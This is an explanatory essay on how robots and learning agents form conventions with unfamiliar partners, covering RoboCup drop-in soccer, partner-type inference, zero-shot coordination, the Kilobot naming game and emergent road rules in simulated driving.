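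Four of the top five groups in the 2014 drop-in ranking were again in the top five in 2015, so the ranking was not all noise. All four had played drop-in games at the German Open a few months before each contest. That practice may have made them better at playing with strangers, or they may have been the groups that cared most.

A team's own robots have much in common that a stranger lacks. In 2026 the league merged into a new Humanoid Soccer League, and *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) explains how the German team that won in 2013 and 2014 now coordinates up to eleven of its own robots. No robot is in charge. Each one works out positions for the whole team from the locations that the players have broadcast. It uses its own last broadcast location, even when it has a better estimate, so that every player does the same calculation and gets the same answer. A stranger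 that used its better estimate could assign itself a position that a teammate had already taken.

In 2014 and 2015, the five best drop-in robots also formed an "all-star" team and played the main champion, rUNSWift. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result because rUNSWift had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots' programmers had made them wary of teammates, and that the robots couldn't adapt to good ones. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one game.

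### Working out what kind of partner one has

The organisers had expected every robot to try to cooperate, but five of the 23 groups that described their 2015 strategy had robots that looked for the ball and kicked it towards the goal whatever their teammates did. Three groups kept their robots in their own half. The other 15 had robots that could switch roles, and so could leave the ball to a teammate.

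A robot would play better if it could tell which kind of teammate it had. The main method for this starts with a list of possible partner *types* and a probability for each. A type is a rule that predicts how such a partner acts in a given situation. Whenever the partner acts, the robot multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then picks its *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

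Take two types, a "chaser" that always wants the ball and a "sharer" that leaves it to whoever is nearer. The 2015 descriptions, without the three defensive robots, give starting probabilities of 25% and 75%. Suppose that when the drop-in robot is nearer the ball, a chaser goes for it anyway 90% of the time and a sharer 20% of the time, perhaps because it has misjudged the distance. The teammate goes for it:

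- chaser: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- sharer: 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15

Dividing by the total of 0.375 gives a 60% chance that the teammate is a chaser. If the teammate does the same again, the chance rises to 87%.

A single observation can change what the robot should do. Suppose the team gains 3 if only the drop-in robot goes for the ball, gains 2 if only the teammate goes, gains nothing if neither goes, and loses 2 if both go and collide. At the start, the chance that the teammate goes is 37.5%, so going is worth 1.125 on average and staying back is worth 0.75. After the first observation, that chance rises to 62%. Going is then worth −0.1 and staying back 1.24, so the robot should leave the ball to the teammate.

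B-Human used a much simpler check of this kind. Its robot compared where a teammate reported the ball with where it saw the ball itself, and trusted the teammate once the two positions had agreed several times within a certain period. In 2015, seven groups ignored all incoming messages, nine used them, and three, including B-Human, filtered them for plausibility. Groups that assessed their teammates' reliability generally did well, although the Taiwanese robot that finished fifth used no messages and just found the ball and kicked it.

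A robot's teammates may be learning too, so it can be worthwhile to choose an action for what they will learn from it. Stone and colleagues describe a midfielder who can pass to any of three forwards. Its new teammate can reach only two of them, and always passes to whichever of the two has done better so far. Even though the third forward is the best, the midfielder may do better to pass occasionally to one of the other two, so that the newcomer sees how good that forward is. Such a pass is less likely to succeed than one to the best forward, so it helps the team only if enough of the game remains for the newcomer to use what it has learned.

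### A partner that fits neither type

The teammate might instead be one of the three defensive robots, which the list left out. Such a robot goes for the ball only in its own half. After seeing it go for two balls there, the drop-in robot is 87% sure that its teammate is a chaser. If the ball then rolls into the other half, the drop-in robot hangs back for the supposed chaser, the defender stays in its own half, and neither goes for the ball.

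The robot's estimate falls to 46%, which still favours hanging back, so the same thing happens again. The estimate drops to 10% only after this second failure, and the robot then starts going for the ball. When play returns to its own half, it runs into the defender twice before it changes its behaviour. More observations don't fix this, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so one of the two types must look like the better explanation even though both are wrong.

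A robot could guard against this by also checking how well its best-fitting type predicts the partner, and playing cautiously if the predictions are poor. Designers could also add a "defender" type, but a longer list takes more observations to narrow down. A NAO sees only a small part of the pitch and can hardly tell robots apart, since they all look alike. In an early study of impromptu teams, by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, the newcomer had hundreds of simulated games to learn which plays worked. Genter and colleagues expected type-based methods to struggle in drop-in games, where robots must do all their learning during the match and from noisy information.

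### Zero-shot coordination and other-play

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working well with an independently trained partner from the start. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, distinguish it from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent may adapt while it plays. Other researchers distinguish the two less sharply. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), for example, treats both as ad hoc teamwork.

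Agents often learn by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves, which can teach them habits that no stranger could guess. For example, a passer and a receiver might both have to choose the left wing, the right wing or the centre. If they choose the same wing, the pass always succeeds. If they both choose the centre, which is more crowded, it succeeds 80% of the time. Self-play will settle on a wing, but which one depends on chance early in training. Two robots from the same training run then succeed every time. If half of all training runs settle on left and half on right, robots from different runs succeed only half the time.

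The "other-play" method, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right. During training, the program applies a random relabelling to one partner, so that half the time its "left" is the other's "right". "Always left" then succeeds in only half of the practice passes. Choosing the centre still succeeds 80% of the time, because swapping left and right doesn't move the centre, so the robots learn to choose it. Robots trained independently will make the same choice because it isn't arbitrary, and the centre thus becomes a focal point without any shared culture.

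With a familiar partner, other-play lowers the success rate from 100% to 80%. It also requires the designer to know the symmetries, and it helps only if the other company trained its robots in a similar way. For example, a partner that learned "always left" by self-play will never receive a pass through the centre. If opponents block the centre completely, other-play gives the robots no way to choose between the wings on the first attempt.

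### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Among recent trials, the one by Li and colleagues most resembles the drop-in games, because its final stage used physical robots. Small drones, and in a separate arena four-legged robots, had to catch two targets that moved twice as fast as they did. The researchers trained the robots with a growing pool of partners, more often choosing those that were hard to work with. In simulation, with two unfamiliar teammates, the drones succeeded 82% of the time, against 72% for the best rival method. When the obstacles were also unfamiliar, the drones' success rate fell to 44%, against 43% for the next-best method, and their collision rate was 55%.

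Li and colleagues report that the learned behaviour carried over to the physical robots without further training, but give no separate success rates for those runs. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot, and a central planner ran the learned program and sent out the commands. The robots therefore didn't have to work out their own positions or decide whether to believe a message, which were the footballers' main difficulties. The researchers also chose all the "unfamiliar" partners themselves. The drop-in games of 2013 to 2015 were therefore a more demanding test of cooperation with strangers.

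The other recent trials took place in simulation. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use inference about types to help a robot carry a beam with a partner whose joints may be damaged. Each type is a possible set of limits on the partner's movement, and the simplest setting has 2,665 of them. The helper first watches the partner carry a load with another robot, then scores each type by how well it explains what both robots did. The other robot's behaviour matters because it may be making up for a movement that the partner can't perform. Ye and colleagues report that the helper then does nearly as well on a new task as one that was told the true limits. However, the simulated partner chooses its actions using the same model that the helper uses to interpret them, so the result doesn't show how well the helper would do with a partner that fits none of the types.

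The NAOs often could not see their partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an agent that estimates where a hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. The agent had the highest average score on three simulated benchmarks.

Researchers have often tried to prepare agents for strangers by training them with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026) argue that this often falls short, and instead vary the situations by blocking off some states of the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge range of generated tasks. These agents cooperated with real people better than competing methods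 did. This may work because a habit such as "always go left" is of little use when the layout keeps changing.

Tasks with simulated physics remain hard. In *Moving Out*, a 2025 benchmark, agents work with programs that stand in for human partners. On one of its maps, a zero-shot method completed 63% of the task with partners like those in training and 38% with new ones. The method introduced with the benchmark fell only from 79% to 71% on that map, but from 60% to 39% on another.

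### Adapting for one match

A drop-in robot that leaves the ball to a chaser has adapted to its partner, but the two have not formed a convention. The chaser does not rely on the drop-in robot to leave the ball and would chase it anyway. After the match, the drop-in robot's estimate of its teammate is useless because its next teammates will be different. The rules also forbade programmers from giving a robot information about which others to trust. A convention would require both robots to rely on the practice, and the practice would have to continue after a newcomer replaced one of them.

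Some things carried over from year to year, but only through people. After the 2014 and 2015 contests, most groups wrote a paragraph on their strategy, and the league published these for others to read before the next contest. More robots played goalkeeper in 2015, which Genter and colleagues attributed to the new scoring.

Adaptation can also fail when both robots adapt. Suppose two robots run the inference program described above, with the same numbers, and are equally far from the ball. Both go for it and collide. Each now estimates a 60% chance that the other is a chaser, so both hang back. Seeing the other hang back lowers each robot's estimate to 16%, so both go for the ball again. This happens because each robot treats its partner's type as fixed, although the partner keeps changing its behaviour in response.

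A rule that the robot with the lower shirt number plays the ball would have solved this. Every message in the drop-in games already contained the sender's number, and B-Human's robots now use player numbers to break ties when they vote on tactics. But a drop-in robot could not rely on unfamiliar teammates to follow such a rule.

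## A robot swarm that agrees on a word

Robots much simpler than the footballers have agreed on an arbitrary choice by themselves. In *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, Trianni, De Simone and colleagues (2016) programmed groups of up to 35 Kilobots to settle on a single word, without telling them which one.

Kilobots are small, cheap robots that researchers use for experiments with large groups. They crawl across a flat surface at about 1 cm per second and swap 10-byte infrared messages with close neighbours. They can't use their sensors to avoid obstacles, so they bump into walls and one another.

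### The naming game

The robots played the *naming game*, which the computer scientist Luc Steels devised in the 1990s to study how a population could come to share a vocabulary. Researchers have since had people play versions of it, and more recently language models. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, sets out a simple form. All agents face the same object, and each keeps a list of words for it, which is empty at the start. At every step, chance picks one agent as speaker and another as hearer, and they follow these rules:

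- The speaker picks a word at random from its own list and sends it to the hearer. If the list is empty, the speaker invents a word.
- If the hearer lacks the word, it adds the word to its list.
- If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.

Nobody counts votes, and no agent needs to know how many others there are.

On the Kilobots, a speaker broadcasts to every robot in range instead of one partner, and only the hearers update their lists. The speaker gets no reply to show whether any hearer already had its word. Each robot broadcasts on its own timer, every few seconds, whereas the original game has one speaker at a time.

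### Four robots and two words

Suppose four Kilobots stand in a row, each in range of only the robots next to it. To keep the example short, they stay put and broadcast one at a time. Each row of the table shows the four robots' lists after a broadcast.

| Broadcast | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 invents "red" | red | red | – | – |
| Robot 4 invents "blue" | red | red | blue | blue |
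| Robot 2 sends "red" | red | red | blue, red | blue |
| Robot 3 sends "red" | red | red | blue, red | blue, red |
| Robot 2 sends "red" | red | red | red | blue, red |
| Robot 3 sends "red" | red | red | red | red |

At the fourth broadcast, robot 3 has two words and happens to pick "red", which robot 2 already has. In the original game, if these two had been partners, robot 3 would have dropped "blue" at once. Here it keeps both words until it hears "red" again. If it had picked "blue", robots 2 and 3 would both have had two words, with a robot committed to "red" on one side of them and a robot committed to "blue" on the other. The two words would then have been equally likely to win.

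Once every list holds only "red", no robot has anything else to send, so the agreement lasts. It should usually survive a change of members too, though Trianni and colleagues didn't test this. If a new robot replaces robot 4 and hears "red" before it speaks, it adopts that word. If it speaks first, it invents a word and robot 3 adds it to its list. Robot 3 will probably soon hear "red" from robot 2, though, and drop the new word.

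### Why one word wins

A word that gets ahead tends to pull further ahead, because an agent with two words on its list is more likely to hear the commoner one next and discard the other. Baronchelli (2010), in *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, worked this out for a large *well-mixed* population, in which any agent can meet any other, at the stage when only two words remain. Let *m* be the share of agents that have only "red" minus the share that have only "blue", and let *u* be the share that have both. The average rate at which red's lead changes depends on who updates after a match:

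| Who updates | Rate of change of *m* |
|---|---|
| Speaker and hearer | *um* |
| Hearer only | *um*/2 |
| Speaker only | 0 |

The Kilobots drop the speaker's update, which halves the tendency towards agreement. In simulations without this update, the time to agreement still grew with population size as it did in the original game. If only speakers update, there is no such tendency, and the population reaches agreement only through random fluctuations, which takes far longer.

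The hearer-only game is less robust, however, when agents sometimes fail to clear their lists after a match. In the original game, agents still reach agreement as long as they clear their lists more than a third of the time, while the hearer-only game requires more than half.

### How the effort grows with the population

In a well-mixed population of *N* agents, the number of interactions before everyone agrees grows roughly as *N*¹·⁵. Early on, the agents invent about *N*/2 different words. Their lists then get longer, because a hearer rarely has the word it receives. Eventually the lists overlap enough for matches to become common, and all but one word quickly disappear.

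*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008) has a neat argument for how long the lists get. Suppose each agent has about *w* words, spread evenly over the *N*/2 in circulation. The hearer then has the speaker's word with probability 2*w*/*N*. A failed exchange adds one word to the lists, while a match removes about 2*w*, since two lists collapse. The lists stop growing when gains and losses balance:

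1 ≈ (2*w*/*N*) × 2*w*, so *w* ≈ √*N*/2.

That is about 5 words per agent in a population of 100, and 50 in a population of 10,000.

Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues found in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* that if agents can only interact with their nearest neighbours on a grid, each needs to remember only a few words, however large the population, but agreement takes much longer than without this restriction.

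| Who can interact | Interactions needed grow as | With ten times the agents | Longest lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with anyone | *N*¹·⁵ | about 32 times as many | grow as √*N* |
| Neighbours on a square grid | *N*² | 100 times as many | stay short |
| Neighbours on a line | *N*³ | 1,000 times as many | stay short |

Local contact slows agreement across the whole group because neighbours meet repeatedly and soon share a word, which divides the grid into patches that use different words. Exchanges inside a patch only repeat the word everyone there already has, so change can happen only along the borders. When agents are arranged in a line, the border between two patches drifts back and forth at random.

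A randomly drifting border takes about *x*² moves to cover a distance of *x*. With *N* agents taking turns, a given border moves about once every *N* interactions, so a patch needs around *N* × *x*² interactions to grow to a width of *x*. It has to span the whole population to win. On a line, the width is *N*, which gives *N*³ interactions. On a square grid, the width is √*N*, which gives *N*². Borders on a square grid also tend to straighten out, but Baronchelli and colleagues found in simulations that the formula still holds.

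Adding a few long-distance links to a network of mostly local ones makes agreement much faster. The time again grows as *N*¹·⁵, and the lists stay short. Robots can get a similar benefit by moving, because they carry their words into other patches. In *Consensus in networks of mobile communicating agents*, Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera (2011) simulated 100 moving points and found that fast ones mixed well enough to agree as one population, while slow ones first formed separate clusters with different words. Even points with a very short range eventually agreed, because movement brought the clusters into contact.

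### From moving points to physical robots

Trianni and colleagues began with a similar abstract model, in which between 10 and 500 points moved around a box 1 m square and broadcast to others up to 10 cm away. The points broadcast every 10 to 50 seconds and changed direction at intervals in the same range. Each point has on average one neighbour in range when there are 32 points and about 4.5 when there are 143, which is enough for chains of neighbours to link nearly the whole population.

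Larger populations agreed sooner. This need not contradict the scaling results, which come from counting interactions one at a time, because these agents broadcast in parallel. The box also stayed the same size, so adding agents gave each of them more neighbours.

Above 143 agents, movement made little difference. With 300 agents, the time to agreement grew roughly as the square root of the interval between broadcasts. Agents that broadcast a quarter as often therefore took about twice as long to agree, but each needed only half as many broadcasts. Between 32 and 143 agents, movement mattered more than how often the agents broadcast. Below 32, many broadcasts reached nobody.

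The researchers then simulated Kilobots with bodies, imprecise motors and slow turns, in an arena with walls. Finally, they put 5, 20 or 35 physical Kilobots in an arena 45 cm square, where the robots broadcast and turned every 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds. They did 20 runs for each of the nine combinations of group size and interval, and compared them with 200 simulated runs per combination.

| Physical Kilobots | Robots per square metre | Average neighbours in range |
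|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 99 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 173 | 5.4 |

(The neighbour counts follow from the formula that Trianni and colleagues use, which ignores walls, so the true averages were somewhat lower.)

Each robot showed its word as a coloured light and turned the light off while it had several words or none. In one run with 20 robots, small clusters of different colours appeared, then vanished one after another until a single colour remained. Trianni and colleagues measured how long each run took to reach agreement. Physical and simulated Kilobots took about equally long, and both were slightly slower than the moving points.

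### Collisions and lost messages

Collisions were one reason the robots were slower. In the abstract model, an agent that keeps a straight course for longer travels further and mixes more, but a Kilobot may spend that time pushing against a wall or another robot. Simulated Kilobots got stuck in clusters that quickly agreed on a word but had little contact with other clusters. When they changed direction only every 50 seconds, groups of 32 to 143 robots took about the same time to agree, regardless of their size or how often they broadcast. Turning also slowed the robots, since a Kilobot pivots at about 36 degrees per second and needs five seconds to face the other way.

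The clusters' one advantage, which grids share, was shorter word lists. Most robots heard only one word, so they stored fewer words than the freely moving points did. This is useful on a Kilobot, which has little memory.

The physical robots did better than the simulated ones when they broadcast every 2.5 seconds. Trianni and colleagues attribute this to lost messages, which their simulation left out. If one robot has only "red", its neighbour has only "blue", and they broadcast at the same moment, each adds the other's word and neither word leads. If the "blue" message is lost, "red" leads because both robots have it and only the second has "blue".

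Trianni and colleagues also note that agents need fewer broadcasts when they broadcast less often. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the abstract model those agents still took more time to agree. The researchers left simulating lost messages to future work, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

The physical experiment was also too small to test the scaling results. The arena was only four and a half times as wide as the robots' range, so no patch had far to spread. The evidence for larger swarms comes from simulation.

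### Words that change what robots do

The Kilobots' word had no use. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Trianni co-wrote, points out that the robots wandered in the same way before and after they agreed on it. Unlike the robots in the passing game, a Kilobot did no better by agreeing than by disagreeing.

Later studies have tried to connect the words to a task. Trianni (2022), in *Emergent naming conventions in a foraging robot swarm*, studied robots that collect resources from several places and name those places. Contact between robots during the task was not enough to produce a useful vocabulary, and the way they used words also had to depend on how they foraged.

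Cambier and colleagues describe another approach, in which each "word" is a setting in the program that makes robots gather in groups. A robot with a good setting ends up among many others, so more robots receive its broadcasts and its setting spreads. Random errors in the messages supply new settings for the swarm to try. Cambier, Albani and colleagues (2021) tested such rules on simulated and physical robots in *Cultural evolution of probabilistic aggregation in synthetic swarms*, and report that the rules adapted better to different conditions than conventional methods did. This is closer to forming a norm than the 2016 experiment was, because what the robots pass on changes how they behave. But a designer still decided which setting could vary and what it controlled.

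In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023), by March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues, kilobots chose among options of different quality, as bees do when they look for a nest site. The robots reached a consensus without a leader. The University of Barcelona reports that the strength of the consensus depended partly on how crowded the swarm was and how the robots moved, since these determined whether information could travel beyond a robot's immediate neighbours. Density and movement therefore matter outside the naming game as well.

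### What the designers supplied

The 2016 experiment shows that physical robots can settle an arbitrary choice without a manager, despite collisions and lost messages. Nobody picked the winning word, and no robot had a special role. But the designers supplied everything else, including the program, message format and rule for updating lists that all the robots shared.

The makers of rival robots would first have to agree on all of this. If they can, they could probably also agree that the robot on the right goes first, and the robots wouldn't need the game. The game is more useful for choices that designers can't list in advance. Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera mention robots that explore an unknown environment and need names for the places they find. Delivery robots might similarly need a name for a gap between parked beds before they could agree to use it as a passing place.

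Even then, the robots would have to know that they were talking about the same gap. The naming game avoids this problem because it has only one object and no word can mean two things. Baronchelli cautions that the hearer's feedback may matter much more when words can be ambiguous, as "right" was for the robots that met head-on in the corridor.

The robots invent a word by drawing a random number. This is much easier than inventing a new action, such as swapping loads across a blocked corridor, because any number works as well as any other and the robot that hears it only has to store it.

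Agreeing by message is safer than learning by trial and error on the road, where a failed attempt may cause a collision instead of just wasting a message. But a robot can't tell when the whole swarm has agreed. If it hears only its own word, it may just be in the middle of a patch of robots that share that word. If the word were a rule about who goes first, the robot could follow it safely for weeks and then collide with the first robot it met from another patch.

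The choice may also favour some robots over others. In Baronchelli's simulations of broadcasting on networks, an agent's chance of its word winning rose roughly in proportion to its number of neighbours, so an agent with 40 neighbours was about ten times as likely to win as one with 4. (In the original game, well-connected agents were less likely to win.) This doesn't matter for Kilobots, since none of them benefits from a particular word. But a delivery company might want the rule that sends its own robots first, and could place them where many others would hear them. It could also program them never to delete that rule from their lists, which the naming game doesn't penalise.

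## Simulated drivers that learn or propose rules of the road

The Kilobots agreed by sending one another words, but drivers can settle on a rule without messages if each keeps a record of how its own meetings have gone. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied one of the simplest ways to do this, in a population whose members meet in random pairs.

### Choosing what has paid most

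They called their rule *highest cumulative reward*. An agent adds up what each of its actions has earned over a fixed stretch of recent meetings. It switches to another action only if that action's total is higher than its current action's.

Suppose four cars share a road with no lane markings and repeatedly meet head-on in pairs. If both cars keep left or both keep right, each scores 1. Otherwise each scores −1. The table shows which side each car will use next, with its total scores for left and right in brackets.

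| Meeting | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left (0, 0) | left (0, 0) | right (0, 0) | right (0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 clash | right (−1, 0) | left (0, 0) | left (0, −1) | right (0, 0) |
| 2 and 3 match | right (−1, 0) | left (1, 0) | left (1, −1) | right (0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 clash | right (−1, −1) | left (0, 0) | left (1, −1) | right (0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 clash | left (−1, −2) | left (0, 0) | left (0, −1) | right (0, 0) |
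| 3 and 4 clash | left (−1, −2) | left (0, 0) | left (−1, −1) | left (0, −1) |

After the first meeting, both cars change sides, so they would clash again if they met straight away. By the end, all four cars keep left. If they remember everything, each further meeting adds 1 to both cars' totals for left, and no car switches again.

The cars never see which side their partner chose, but with only two options, the payoff is enough to determine it. A car that kept left and lost a point must have met one that kept right. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in this game, their rule amounts to each car choosing the side its partners have chosen more often. A side that becomes more common therefore tends to become more common still, much as words did in the naming game.

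They also proved that, given enough meetings, the whole population will almost certainly end up on one side and stay there. The proof relies on a lucky run in which two agents that already agree meet each other repeatedly until everyone else's memory has run out, then meet the others one by one and win them over. This is extremely unlikely in any particular stretch, but its probability isn't zero, so it happens eventually, though the argument allows for an astronomically long wait.

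They also prove that for *n* agents that learn only from their own experience, the number of meetings needed grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*, because agents that have met nobody can't have learned anything. If 100 agents meet in random pairs, then after about 230 meetings, one agent on average still hasn't met any other.

The rule's actual speed is known only from simulation. Shoham and Teennenholtz ran 4,000 simulations, each with 100 agents and 800 meetings. In 3,010 of the runs, more than 85 agents ended up on the same side. The number of such runs rose to 3,298 when agents wiped their records each time they switched sides. Forgetting helps because old experience comes from a time when the others behaved differently. When agents remembered only the population's last 3*n* meetings, where *n* is the number of agents, everyone agreed within 3*n* log *n* meetings. That is about 1,400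 meetings for 100 agents, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

The proof of eventual agreement also covers a game in which each agent gains by cheating, no matter what its partner does, just as a robot gains by unloading in the narrow stretch of corridor. But in simulations of this game, the rule took so long to produce cooperation that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered it useless for most practical purposes. Agents that learn from their own payoffs may therefore be good at forming conventions but bad at forming norms that require them to resist temptation.

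### Right of way among random partners

On an open road both drivers should do the same thing, but at a crossing one should go and the other wait. Sen and Airiau studied both situations as games in 2007. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), which Sen co-wrote, credits them with first proposing *social learning*, where each agent uses a standard learning algorithm to learn from repeated meetings with many partners. In this model, a norm is an equilibrium that the whole population plays consistently.

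Yang and colleagues describe two cars that reach a junction from neighbouring roads. Each gets 1 if exactly one of them goes, and −1 if both go or both wait. "Yield to the left" is one possible norm, and yielding to the right would work equally well.

Which rules can survive depends partly on how many partners each car meets. Two cars that only ever met each other could settle on one always going and the other always waiting. In a large population where half the cars always go and half always wait, half of all meetings fail, so every car averages 0. A few cars that yield to the left also average 0 against the rest, but they get 1 whenever they meet each other. As they become more common, cars do better by waiting when another car is on their left and going when it is on their right. Drivers that learn a separate action for each position will therefore drift towards yielding to the left.

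Researchers disagree somewhat about how well this kind of learning works when agents have more options. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulations, the number of options had to more than quadruple before the number of successful runs halved. Yang and colleagues, however, report that most methods become very slow or never converge when agents have many actions to choose from. The difference is probably due to Shoham and Tennenholtz letting each agent observe its partner's choice when there are more than two options, whereas the agents of Yang and colleagues know only their own actions and payoffs. A driver with 20 options that learns only that it failed still has 19 others to try. Yang and colleagues speed up learning by adding managers, in the form of supervisors that collect reports from groups of agents and send back instructions.

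### Robots with reflexes

In all these games, agents commit to an action before they know the outcome, but physical robots can change course as they approach each other. In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) used pairs of simulated two-wheeled robots to test what this ability adds.

The game was the "Battle of the Exes", named after a separated couple who both want to go to the better of two cafés but would rather not meet. Each robot drove towards one of two spots, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 2 or 4, depending on the version. If both robots went to the same spot, neither got a reward. The spots swapped places at random between rounds, and each pair played 50 or 60 rounds.

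Each robot had sensors on its left and right that detected the two spots and the other robot. Two reflexes turned it towards rewards and away from the other robot. A learning program used only the result of the last round (the larger reward, the smaller one or a tie) to select one of three options, which were to go for the larger reward, go for the smaller one, or leave the round to the reflexes. If the program picked a spot, it switched off the robot's attraction to the other spot, but the robot still avoided collisions.

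Robots with both reflexes and learning collected 86% of the available reward when the better spot was worth 2, and 88% when it was worth 4. In an earlier experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, people playing a version in which they could change course collected 85% and 84%. Robots that had to commit at the start of each round and could only learn between rounds collected 45% and 46%. That is slightly worse than the 50% that two robots would collect by choosing at random, since they would tie half the time.

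Some pairs did form conventions. In one pair the robots took turns getting the larger reward, and in another the same robot kept getting it. These conventions were most common when robots could change course and the better spot gave a reward of 4. As Freire and colleagues widened the gap between the rewards further, up to 32 versus 1, the robots relied on their reflexes in fewer rounds.

But the robot pairs' outcomes were about twice as hard to predict from earlier rounds as those of human pairs. The robots' high scores therefore came largely from swerving apart in time, and much less from knowing who would go where. Two delivery robots might likewise pass each other smoothly for months without having any rule, and the lack of one would become apparent only in a corridor too narrow to swerve in.

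### Rules that appear in traffic

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, put more cars on more realistic roads, including junctions copied from recorded city streets. Each car received the last five scans from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, from which it could infer how others were moving. It also received its own speed, the distance and direction to its destination, and the state of any traffic signal it was facing.

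A car got 1 for arriving and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. In a collision between two cars, both lost the point, whoever caused it. Small penalties for jerky driving and for the distance still to go encouraged smooth, quick trips. The reward didn't mention lanes, signals or priority. Even so, Pal and colleagues found seven familiar habits:

| Habit | What they measured | Result |
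|---|---|---|
| Obeying signals | Which signal cars saw as they entered a junction | Fewer violations with more cars or worse sensors |
| Keeping to lanes | Distance from the middle of the road | Eight cars formed two lanes on the right |
| Right of way | Whether the first to arrive was the first to leave | 85% of the time |
| Signalling to the car behind | Link between a one-bit message and the sender's heading | Stronger with worse sensors |
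| Fast lanes | Position of faster and slower cars | Faster cars on the right |
| Keeping a safe gap | Room to slow to the speed of the car in front | 98% of the time |
| Slowing for pedestrians | Distance from people crossing | Most cars stayed over 6 metres away |

Crowding and poor sensors did the most to make the cars follow rules. A car with the junction to itself had no reason to obey the signal, and a car that could see everything could often cross safely on red. Pal and colleagues deleted a random share of the cars' laser scanner readings. Cars kept to lanes more consistently when 25% or 50% of the readings were missing, because lanes let a driver predict where others are likely to be even when it can't see them. When 75% were missing, the cars learned poorly. With too few cars on the road, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout instead of forming lanes.

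Some of the choices were clearly arbitrary. The cars received the signal only as a number, and the researchers had to watch each trained group to find out which number had come to mean "stop". The faster cars ended up on the right, whereas people in countries that drive on the right usually overtake on the left.

Two of the percentages are less impressive than they look. Pal and colleagues counted a gap as safe if the car behind could match the speed of the car in front before hitting it, assuming the car in front didn't brake. A car following at the same speed passes this test at any distance, and recorded human drivers passed it 99.6% of the time. The figure for right of way comes from a junction that also had traffic signals, and cars that arrive first will often leave first without any rule. Compliance did rise during training, so the cars learned something, but the 85% has no baseline.

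The cars also shared one neural network, so any change to it changed every car at once. In the four-car example, each car had its own record, and the population had to reach agreement. The shared-network experiment shows that lanes and priority are useful to drivers who want to arrive quickly and safely, but it doesn't show how cars with separate programs would come to choose the same lane. The designers had also supplied the traffic signals, so the cars only had to find a use for them.

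### Self-play on a very large scale

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and their program practised over 1.6 billion km. They report that the program averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

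Self-play can teach habits that a stranger could not guess, as with the robots that always passed to one wing. But the program did better than earlier ones on recorded scenes with human drivers, despite training on no human data. This suggests that much of safe driving is the same whoever else is on the road.

However, the designers helped more than the paper's title implies. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, as well as randomised training conditions, to produce natural driving. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers. Cornelisse and colleagues also warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise lists the gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of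 the main obstacles to using such programs on real roads.

Cornelisse and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy than tuning rewards. They first trained a small program to imitate recorded drivers. Then they trained another by self-play, with a simple reward and a penalty that grew as its choices became less like the imitator's. They tested the result on 10,000 new scenes of nine seconds each, both among copies of itself and among cars that replayed what human drivers had done:

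| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play training cut at-fault collisions with outsiders by two thirds. The cars also drove more patiently, taking an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene instead of 38, although they left the road slightly more often. Imitation alone had the opposite weakness to self-play. Cars trained only on recordings of people drove tolerably well around people but often crashed into copies of themselves.

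Even a rate of 0.7% is high, since it means about one at-fault collision for every 21 minutes of simulated driving. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because recorded cars follow their old paths without reacting to other cars and may cut in too closely.

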